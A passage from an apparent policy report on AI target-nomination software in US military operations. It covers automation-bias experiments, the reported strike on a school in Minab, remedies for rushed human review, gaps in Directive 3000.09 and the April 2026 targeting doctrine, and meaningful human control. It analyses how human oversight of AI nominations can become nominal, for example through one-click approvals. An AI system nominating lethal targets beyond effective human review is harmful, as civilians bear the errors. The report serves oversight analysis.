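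The catch rates are invented, and real reviewers might lose less accuracy with practice. But the example also assumes that the extra nominations are as good as the first hundred, and they may well be worse, since a force usually runs out of obvious targets. According to Axios's sources, Admiral Cooper had told Washington by July 2026 that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, repeats that account and quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small".

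### Experiments on automation bias

How much people miss depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Few experiments have measured it in soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

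Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. In the easier rounds they could see enough to check the advice themselves.

In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often bad advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets made this switch in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

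They also report that distrust was much more common than over-trust, since both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That comparison is doubtful because they counted advice as followed only when participants changed their answer, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

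The lower rate of over-trust among cadets is better supported, though the experiment can't show that training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, and the researchers surveyed them three years after surveying the public. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, where software fails to raise something and the person doesn't notice, as when a reviewer never learns what the software dropped from a target list.

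People did far worse in a task where they couldn't check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

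| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they never found out whether an answer was correct, so they could not discover that its opinions were worthless. Many of the reversals were reasonable given what participants believed, because someone who is unsure of a memory and thinks the robot is better at the task should defer to it. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better, and most reviewers of real targets would have just as little feedback to correct that belief.

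Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't try to model real targeting procedures. Their participants weren't soldiers, and a real reviewer can look at an image again. Even so, the contrast with the West Point result fits the idea that access to evidence matters more than being asked to decide.

A third experiment suggests that people may defer to machines no more than they do to each other. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with a robot or human adviser on tasks such as validating targets in a simulated command post. The cadets then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

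About 48 per cent changed their answer, and the share was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their first answer. No group answered a second time without advice, so some might have changed anyway. If the result holds for targeting, the special danger of software is that the same program may advise every staff, whereas a persuasive officer influences only one.

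Civilian research gives some grounds for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with nothing at stake. When experts did a task from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Officers reviewing targets are also experts doing their own jobs, but the comparison holds only if their superiors want careful reviews. An officer whose unit has to meet a daily quota has a reason to review targets less carefully.

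Better software may help less than expected. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors when one nomination in ten is wrong, they may catch a smaller share when one in a hundred is wrong, because they rarely find one.

Trusting software too little can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew rejected its output. Teaching reviewers to be suspicious of software in general would therefore be a poor remedy.

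### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and places the school less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Staff had been asking parents by phone to collect their children because bombs had begun to fall on Tehran.

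Reported deaths range from 156 to at least 175. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian casualties, established the names of 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The Associated Press cites that work in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iranian state media settled on 168. Early coverage, such as a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave the highest figure of at least 175. Airwars's 157 is the firmest minimum because it counts named individuals.

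The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections. By comparison, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month. President Trump said in June that he hadn't read the report on Minab and didn't think the United States was to blame.

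Public knowledge of the investigation comes from officials and others who spoke to journalists. They largely agree that the target data were out of date, as WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports. According to The New York Times (2026), the data still labelled the school as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed them to Central Command. By then, however, satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

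One analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target didn't know it was a school.

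Much less is known about AI's role in the strike. Maven supported that day's strikes, but no public evidence shows whether the software proposed the building, moved it up a list or summarised its folder. Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had a role. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, but doesn't describe what the AI did.

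The main rival account does not involve AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say the compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the entry.

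Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation of why the school was a target, but it doesn't explain why the later checks failed. There may have been too many targets to review, as critics of AI suspect, or too few people to review them. A former Pentagon official blamed staff cuts in the office that works on preventing civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cuts had stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists, which colleagues already knew were out of date. It is also unclear whether anyone did the optional vetting of the underlying intelligence. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

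Just Security mentions later reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If those reports are right, the commanders made this decision themselves rather than delegating it to software, because they had the information to refuse and went ahead.

On the available evidence, a person working from the same database without Maven would probably have approved the building too. Whoever had classified it as military years earlier held the real authority, because everyone after that deferred to the entry. Maven could have made this worse by putting more old entries in front of hurried reviewers. To show that, investigators would have to publish who nominated the building and when, how long each reviewer had its folder open, and what the software showed them.

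### Remedies for weak review

One remedy is to separate the people who find targets from those who approve them, so that nobody approves targets to raise their own unit's count. This is not enough if both groups rely on the same evidence. Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of wrong nominations would together miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) if their mistakes were unrelated. If both trust the same database entry, they miss the same errors, and together they still miss 40 per cent. The repeated reviews in Minab seem to have failed in this way. An approver therefore needs at least one source that the nominators didn't use.

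Another proposal is to hide the software's confidence score until the reviewer has made a judgement. This would record the reviewer's unaided judgement, so a commander could send every disagreement between reviewer and software to a third person. It would not remove automation bias. Participants in the three experiments with aircraft, drones and moral dilemmas all answered before they heard any advice, and many still changed their minds.

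Even with the score hidden, reviewers know that the software nominated whatever is in front of them. A stricter version would mix nominated sites with similar ones that the software had passed over and not say which was which. That would take more time, but it would also show reviewers some of what the software left out. Reviewers should eventually see the score, because information about reliability is useful. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

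Defenders of AI argue that it can do some of the checking itself, and Minab supports their argument well. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have found the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

Suppose that, for the team with a thousand nominations a day, the cross-check flags 80 of the 100 wrong nominations and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 good ones. Reviewers spend 12 minutes on each of the 125 flagged cases and catch 80 per cent of the errors among them, or 64. They have about 34 seconds left for each of the other 875 cases and catch no errors there. They would then approve 36 wrong targets, down from 70.

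So AI could roughly halve the errors with the same staff. But 20 of the remaining 36 errors are in cases that the cross-check never flagged, and reviewers would soon learn that unflagged cases are nearly always fine. The software would then have taken over the review of unflagged cases as well as their nomination. The West Point experiment didn't measure this kind of error. Planted errors would measure it if the cross-check couldn't detect some of them.

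Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, a force can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

Congress could require some of this. Just Security compares several bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Under Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, a person would further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. Elissa Slotkin's would require evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained operators. A bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the performance of the people who use it. None of the bills sets out how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. A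 rule could at least ensure enough time by capping nominations at the number that reviewers can properly examine. In the example, a minimum of 20 minutes per nomination would set the cap at 100 a day, and the commander could not act on the other 900 without more reviewers.

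## What US policy covers: Directive 3000.09 and the revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons, and most targeting software in use today is not a weapon. A cap on the number of targets that software can nominate would therefore have no obvious place in the policy. Officials still cite the directive when people ask who controls military AI.

### How the directive sorts weapons

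The latest public version of Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It is meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

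The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy drone arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters without anyone having to choose the particular radar it hits.

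An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is roughly what other writers call a human on the loop.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which is roughly what is meant by having a human in the loop. The weapon may still, without help, find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if their users take care that only the selected targets are likely to be in view when the seeker switches on.

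A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class or a model of tank. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when sent to destroy the launcher on the forest road, but autonomous when sent to destroy any launcher in the forest.

Under the directive, the approval a weapon needs depends on its makers' intentions as well as its hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must still decide whether it attacks. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approval as a fully autonomous one, even if crews never use the autonomous mode. A weapon that nobody intends to operate autonomously doesn't need that approval, even if its software would allow it.

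The directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it does not cover agents that hack an adversary's networks. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this exclusion matters most for target nomination.

### The belief that it requires a human in the loop

Many people think Directive 3000.09 guarantees a human in the loop, and officials have encouraged this belief. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

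The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. It defines weapons that select targets without a person's approval and sets out how officials may approve such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A year later the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, said at a government symposium that he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop each time an autonomous system makes a decision (The Washington Times, 2024).

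The directive requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The judgment can also come before the moment of attack. Before a weapon enters development, senior officials check that its design allows for human judgment in "the envisioned planning and employment processes". A ship's captain with 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile may only be able to exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding to switch on an automatic gun in a particular stretch of sea. A commander considering the depot has hours and could read the whole folder. The standard could reasonably require much more of the commander,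 but the text doesn't specify how much more.

This flexibility is sensible for missile defence, where a ship could be sunk if someone had to approve every shot. It also makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the standard. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a planned strike would seem to fall short of it, but the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for a review, and no limit on how many targets one person may approve.

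The official's claim may still describe what US forces do in practice, since practice can be stricter than policy. Just Security goes further and suggests that a natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though it acknowledges that the Department has never said so directly. The directive's text doesn't really support that reading, because it neither bans such weapons nor lists the ones officials have approved.

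### Senior review, exemptions and testing

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before units receive them for real operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second time. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

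The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
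- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

The Patriot air defence system in its "auto-fire" mode would normally fit the exemption for defending bases if an operator supervises it. A drone that hunted for launchers in the forest would fit none of the four exemptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

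Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including human judgment, legal review and testing. Developers must verify that the software meets its specification, and then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators need training, an interface they can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

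Some of these rules would suit a targeting agent well. For example, an agent that redirected another unit's drone would be showing unanticipated emergent behaviour, and a developer required to look for such behaviour might find it before a headquarters did.

It is hard to tell how strictly officials apply the review. In October 2023, nine months after the revision took effect, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would. Nobody outside the Department can therefore tell how many weapons reviewers have approved, rejected or sent back for changes.

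### Software that proposes and a person who approves

Suppose Agent Network spends a week examining the missile force. It chooses its own searches, follows fuel deliveries, rules out several hundred sites and proposes the fuel store as a target. An officer reads the folder and approves the target, specialists choose a guided missile, and a crew fires it.

Under the directive, the missile is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, because people chose the target before the launch. It is therefore exempt from senior review. The agent is software at a headquarters and carries no weapon. As long as officials treat it as separate from the missile, it falls under the exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems and needs neither senior review nor the directive's tests.

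This result doesn't change if the agent becomes more capable or more independent. If a scout had instead found the fuel store with binoculars and reported it by radio, the officer, the missile and the crew would be the same. The weapon's category would also be the same, because the definitions depend on what a weapon does after someone activates it. The category doesn't depend on who or what nominated the target, how many alternatives the nominator left out or whether it set its own criteria. An agent could therefore score as high as possible for initiative, planning and open-endedness without becoming an autonomous weapon.

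The boundary looks odd given the directive's list of semi-autonomous functions, which includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets." If a drone's onboard computer points out launchers to its operator, the directive covers that function as part of a weapon. It probably doesn't cover headquarters software that points out the same launchers from the same drone's video, even though that software may influence hundreds of strikes and the drone's computer only one.

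There is a case for limiting the directive to weapons, but it depends on officers being able to reject bad advice from other software, and the directive doesn't check that they can. The directive was written for machines that might attack the wrong target with nobody there to stop them. If it covered every program that affected a strike, it might also reach map software and the spreadsheets staff use to rank targets, and officials would have to test all of it to a standard designed for missiles.

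The law of war still governs an attack on the fuel store, and the joint targeting procedure still requires validation. The directive also repeats five ethical principles that the Department adopted in 2020 for its AI in general. One of them calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, which fits poorly with an agent whose job is to decide what to look into. But the principles as the directive quotes them don't require three senior officials to sign anything before a headquarters starts using the agent.

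### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case that tests the directive's definition of a target group. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may search for them one by one.

When the brigade launched the swarm, its target was a particular formation, so the drones were semi-autonomous. One could argue that they still are, since a person selected those tanks and the drones are only looking for them in new places. The counterargument is that a drone can't follow that selection unless it can recognise those particular tanks. If it can recognise only the model of tank, it is now searching for a type of target, and the directive expressly excludes a "particular model of tank" from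 the definition of a specific group.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an operator selects eight tanks within one square kilometre, and they scatter at up to 30 kilometres an hour ten minutes before the drones arrive. Each tank could have gone up to five kilometres in any direction, so the drones must search a circle of about 79 square kilometres. If that circle also contains four tanks of the same model that the operator didn't select, and the drones can't tell the two groups apart, each strike has only a two-in-three chance of hitting a selected tank. If the drones destroy eight tanks, on average two or three will be tanks the operator didn't select.

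The operator never considered those extra tanks, so nobody has checked whether they are lawful targets. They might be, or they might belong to an allied unit using captured vehicles or to a crew that has surrendered.

The directive answers most of this question. For homing munitions, it relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are within the seeker's view when it activates. Tactics could plausibly achieve this over one square kilometre, but much less plausibly over 79. The rule about time and area also applies to both kinds of weapon, so if the drones can no longer complete the attack as the operator intended, they must break off or ask for more input. With a working data link, they could send back pictures and let the operator select each tank again. If jamming has cut the link, they should break off unless the commander's original intention covered a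 wider search.

That last condition is open to dispute, because a commander might say afterwards that the intention had always been to destroy the formation wherever it went. Just Security therefore calls on the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a target group must be, and says it is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible if the swarm broke the law of war. The directive does prohibit commanders from using a weapon in a way that needs senior approval without first getting it. A brigade would break that rule if it launched a swarm expecting it to hunt by type, but might not if the tanks dispersed unexpectedly.

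### An agent's list and a single confirmation

Suppose the agent's proposals feed an automated chain like the one Palantir's representatives described. The agent lists the depot, the fuel store and the railway bridge on a screen. An officer presses "approve" beside the fuel store. The software then picks a missile, sends the coordinates and launches it, with no pilot who could refuse.

This system probably isn't an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text, although it looks much more like one. It can't attack until a person acts, and that person has picked an individual target. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and exempt from senior review, as long as "operator control is retained over the decision to select". Pressing a button once counts as control, regardless of what the officer knew.

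The directive is less clear about who counts as an operator, which it defines as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A drone pilot fits that definition, but an officer who approves targets in a map program may not think of the job as operating a missile, and may have had no training on that missile. If the officer is not an operator, no operator selected the target, and the weapon doesn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

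How much of Directive 3000.09 applies to an AI agent that proposes targets depends on what counts as part of the weapon system. The directive does not define "weapon system" itself and relies on the Department's general dictionary of military terms. If officials treat the agent, the approval screen and the missile as one system, the officer approving targets is its operator, and the whole system needs realistic testing, a clear interface and trained users, but not senior review. If they treat the agent as separate planning software, those requirements cover only the missile and its controls. A program office on a tight schedule would have a reason to prefer the second reading, because less of the system would have to meet the requirements.

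Small changes to the approval step could move the system into another category. If the officer approves a list of 40 named sites with one click, a person has still formally selected each individual target, however little they know about it. If the officer instead approves a general class, such as "any fuel store the agent finds tonight", the system becomes autonomous, even though the officer may have read exactly as much in both cases. The system also becomes autonomous if its software has a setting, intended for use, that skips the confirmation.

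CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. In this view, the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets matters as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. The change would bring Maven and Agent Network under the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training.

It wouldn't by itself bring them under senior review, because a kill chain in which a person confirms each target would be a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is exempt. To require senior approval for the agent, the Pentagon would also have to narrow that exemption, for example by denying it to systems where software chooses which candidates the operator sees.

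Testing would also become harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to get new models quickly. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, further changes need appropriate testing to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Hegseth wants suppliers to deliver new AI models within 30 days of their public release. If each new model counted as a change to a weapon, testers would have to finish within those 30 days or the deadline would slip. The directive encourages automated testing, which would save time, but no automated test shows whether officers still notice a bad target nomination.

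### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine matters more than the directive for software that only proposes targets, because the doctrine describes how staffs find, check and approve targets. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a revised version of the doctrine in April without announcing it. The Pentagon has not published the text, so the public debate relies on Bloomberg's account and other outlets' versions of it.

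Three of those versions agree on the central point but differ on much else. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) comes from a newspaper in Benin, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) comes from the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) is a software company's blog post.

| What the accounts attribute to the doctrine | How well supported it is |
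|---|---|
| A possible move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor | All three report it; Wondrasek quotes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" |
| AI could speed up the targeting cycle | Amoussou reports it, and Wondrasek quotes "increase the tempo of operations" |
| AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" | Wondrasek quotes it |
| A warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" | Wondrasek quotes it |
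| Faster wars and enemies' progress may require fully autonomous systems | Only Sputnik reports it, without making clear whose words these are |
| People will stop approving each strike and hold a veto for a few seconds | Wondrasek's own interpretation, with no quotation behind it |

The interpretation in the last row goes beyond the evidence. Wondrasek writes that the sentence about AI initiating actions ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. But the quoted words refer to "actions", and a targeting manual covers hundreds of actions that aren't strikes, such as opening a target folder, asking for another satellite image, starting a damage assessment or nominating the fuel store. Amoussou describes AI launching "certain steps" of the process under a person's supervision, which is compatible with any of these.

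On that narrower reading, the doctrine describes something the Pentagon already has. Agent Network scans without waiting for a query, so it initiates work. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer had already told reporters in 2024 that the Department was moving from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions, according to The Washington Times.

Even if "actions" includes strikes, the doctrine alone wouldn't be enough to allow them. A weapon that began an attack while a person merely watched would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and would need senior approval under Directive 3000.09 unless it fitted one of the exemptions for defence or non-lethal force. The doctrine is a manual for targeting staffs and doesn't replace that approval. However, the directive doesn't restrict software that starts nominating targets by itself. The doctrine, which outsiders can't read, may be the only document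 that restricts such software.

A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from several years of study and drew on lessons from a range of operations, according to Amoussou and Sputnik. Wondrasek points out that the doctrine's new material on civilian harm appeared only weeks after the Pentagon announced its investigation of the school strike in Minab, which raises the suspicion that the strike prompted it. But if the revision took years, most of the text probably predates the strike, although officials could have added a passage late.

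A defence official separately told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select or strike targets. This is nearly identical to the Department's statement about Agent Network from the same day, and it likewise does not rule out software choosing which sites a person sees. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which supports a narrow reading of "select" that excludes this kind of filtering.

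The doctrine reportedly warns about over-reliance. Such a warning is less useful to a staff with four reviewers and a thousand target nominations than to one with time to check its software, unless the doctrine also sets out how many reviewers a headquarters needs or what they must examine. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine acknowledges the moral dilemmas but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them.

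### The overdue revision of the directive

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of War to produce a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days of 5 June 2026, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

No new version had become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest one available to outsiders. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Delay seems more likely, because the Department cleared the 2023 directive for public release and companies that build weapons need to know which ones require approval. But the memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules could be secret even if the directive is published.

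The White House memorandum describes the update only in broad terms. The update must ensure that the Department adopts AI deliberately and that the systems don't interfere with the chain of command or commanders' operational authority. It must also fit the memorandum's general policies, which favour faster adoption along with reliable and controllable systems. The memorandum doesn't repeat the standard of appropriate human judgment or require the Pentagon to drop it.

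It defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose, and that wording might turn out to matter. Because software isn't an individual, a lawyer could argue that no program may form a link in the chain. But a headquarters could satisfy the definition even if every individual in the chain accepted whatever the software proposed. CFR reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That makes it more important that people in the chain can see what they are answering for.

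Another order in the memorandum might apply more directly to software that proposes targets. It gave two government bodies the same 90 days to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems generally, with requirements for implementation and reporting. Such a policy could cover a program whether or not it is a weapon. It could require a headquarters to record what an agent searched, what it left out and how often reviewers rejected its proposals. The memorandum does not mention these records. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an outside group couldn't sue the Pentagon for missing a deadline.

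Analysts who want to improve the directive disagree about how much to change. Just Security would keep the structure, tighten the definition of a target group and state where agents belong, while CSIS wants a broader definition of the weapon. Others expect looser rules. When the Pentagon ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use", it implied that it would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

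The Pentagon is pressing ahead with the Autonomous Warfare Command, the organisation that would use these rules most. The 30 November memo on the command set deadlines of 4 December for sending implementation guidance to the forces and 31 December for discussing its buying powers with Congress, Vincent reports. Vincent mentions no step for updating Directive 3000.09. A command that buys drones in large numbers will have to decide early whether they are semi-autonomous, and a program designed around the 2023 definitions could need expensive changes if the Pentagon issues new ones a year later.

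### What Congress could add

Congress can make rules that the Pentagon can't waive or rewrite by itself. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The proposed Senate language for the annual defence authorisation act covers human involvement, and the proposed House language would extend Directive 3000.09 to target selection and planning. These proposals will bind the Pentagon only if they are included in the final act.

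The House approach addresses the gap because it would apply whether or not the agent that proposed the fuel store was a weapon. Its effect would depend largely on which of the directive's duties it extended. The requirements to test for emergent behaviour and train users could apply to planning software almost unchanged. Senior review would be harder to extend because it exempts systems in which a person selects the target, and that exemption would be claimed for nearly all nomination software.

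A law that only required human involvement would have a different weakness, because an officer who approves 40 sites with one click is still involved. To exclude that case, Congress would have to specify what the person must be able to see and do. Parts of the separate Senate bills from May and June come closer to doing this, such as Slotkin's demand for evidence on error rates.

Conditions on funding may influence the Pentagon more than definitions do. Craig Douglas Albert, whose argument Wondrasek summarises, wants Congress to fund military AI programmes only if the Pentagon shows in mandatory reports that it complies with the rules, and to suspend funding when it doesn't. This would give officials a reason to collect missing figures, including rejection rates and the results of later checks. It could also give them a reason to report favourable figures, so Congress would need an independent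 audit.

Legislators don't yet have much information. Senator Ruben Gallego, who has questioned Hegseth about the risks to civilians and friendly troops, told NOTUS that the country should think the matter through "before we just run head on into it". In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. For the fuel store, members could usefully ask who decided that the agent was not part of a weapon system, and whether anyone tested it before its first nomination reached a commander.

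## Meaningful human control and whether it reaches proposed targets

US policy applies a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to weapons. Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control", the idea that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. That idea could in principle apply to the agent that proposes a fuel store as a target as well as to the missile that hits it, but diplomats have developed it almost entirely for weapons.

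### From a campaign phrase to the United Nations

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The UK government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know how much control that meant and over what. It asked for meaningful control over "individual attacks". It later argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have such control.

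Governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in May 2014, when they first met to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. A Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 made the legal argument in a 2016 paper that Sari quotes. The duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Moyes takes to mean people. He argues that programming a machine to find and attack an objective, without a person making a legal judgement about that objective at that time, would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, says that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful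 control over it.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of what makes control meaningful. They drew on work about moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Their version has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
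- **Tracing:** someone must be able to trace each outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The system here includes people and institutions as well as the machine. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so an unsupervised drone could in theory satisfy both. A commander could also approve every target and still not satisfy either condition.

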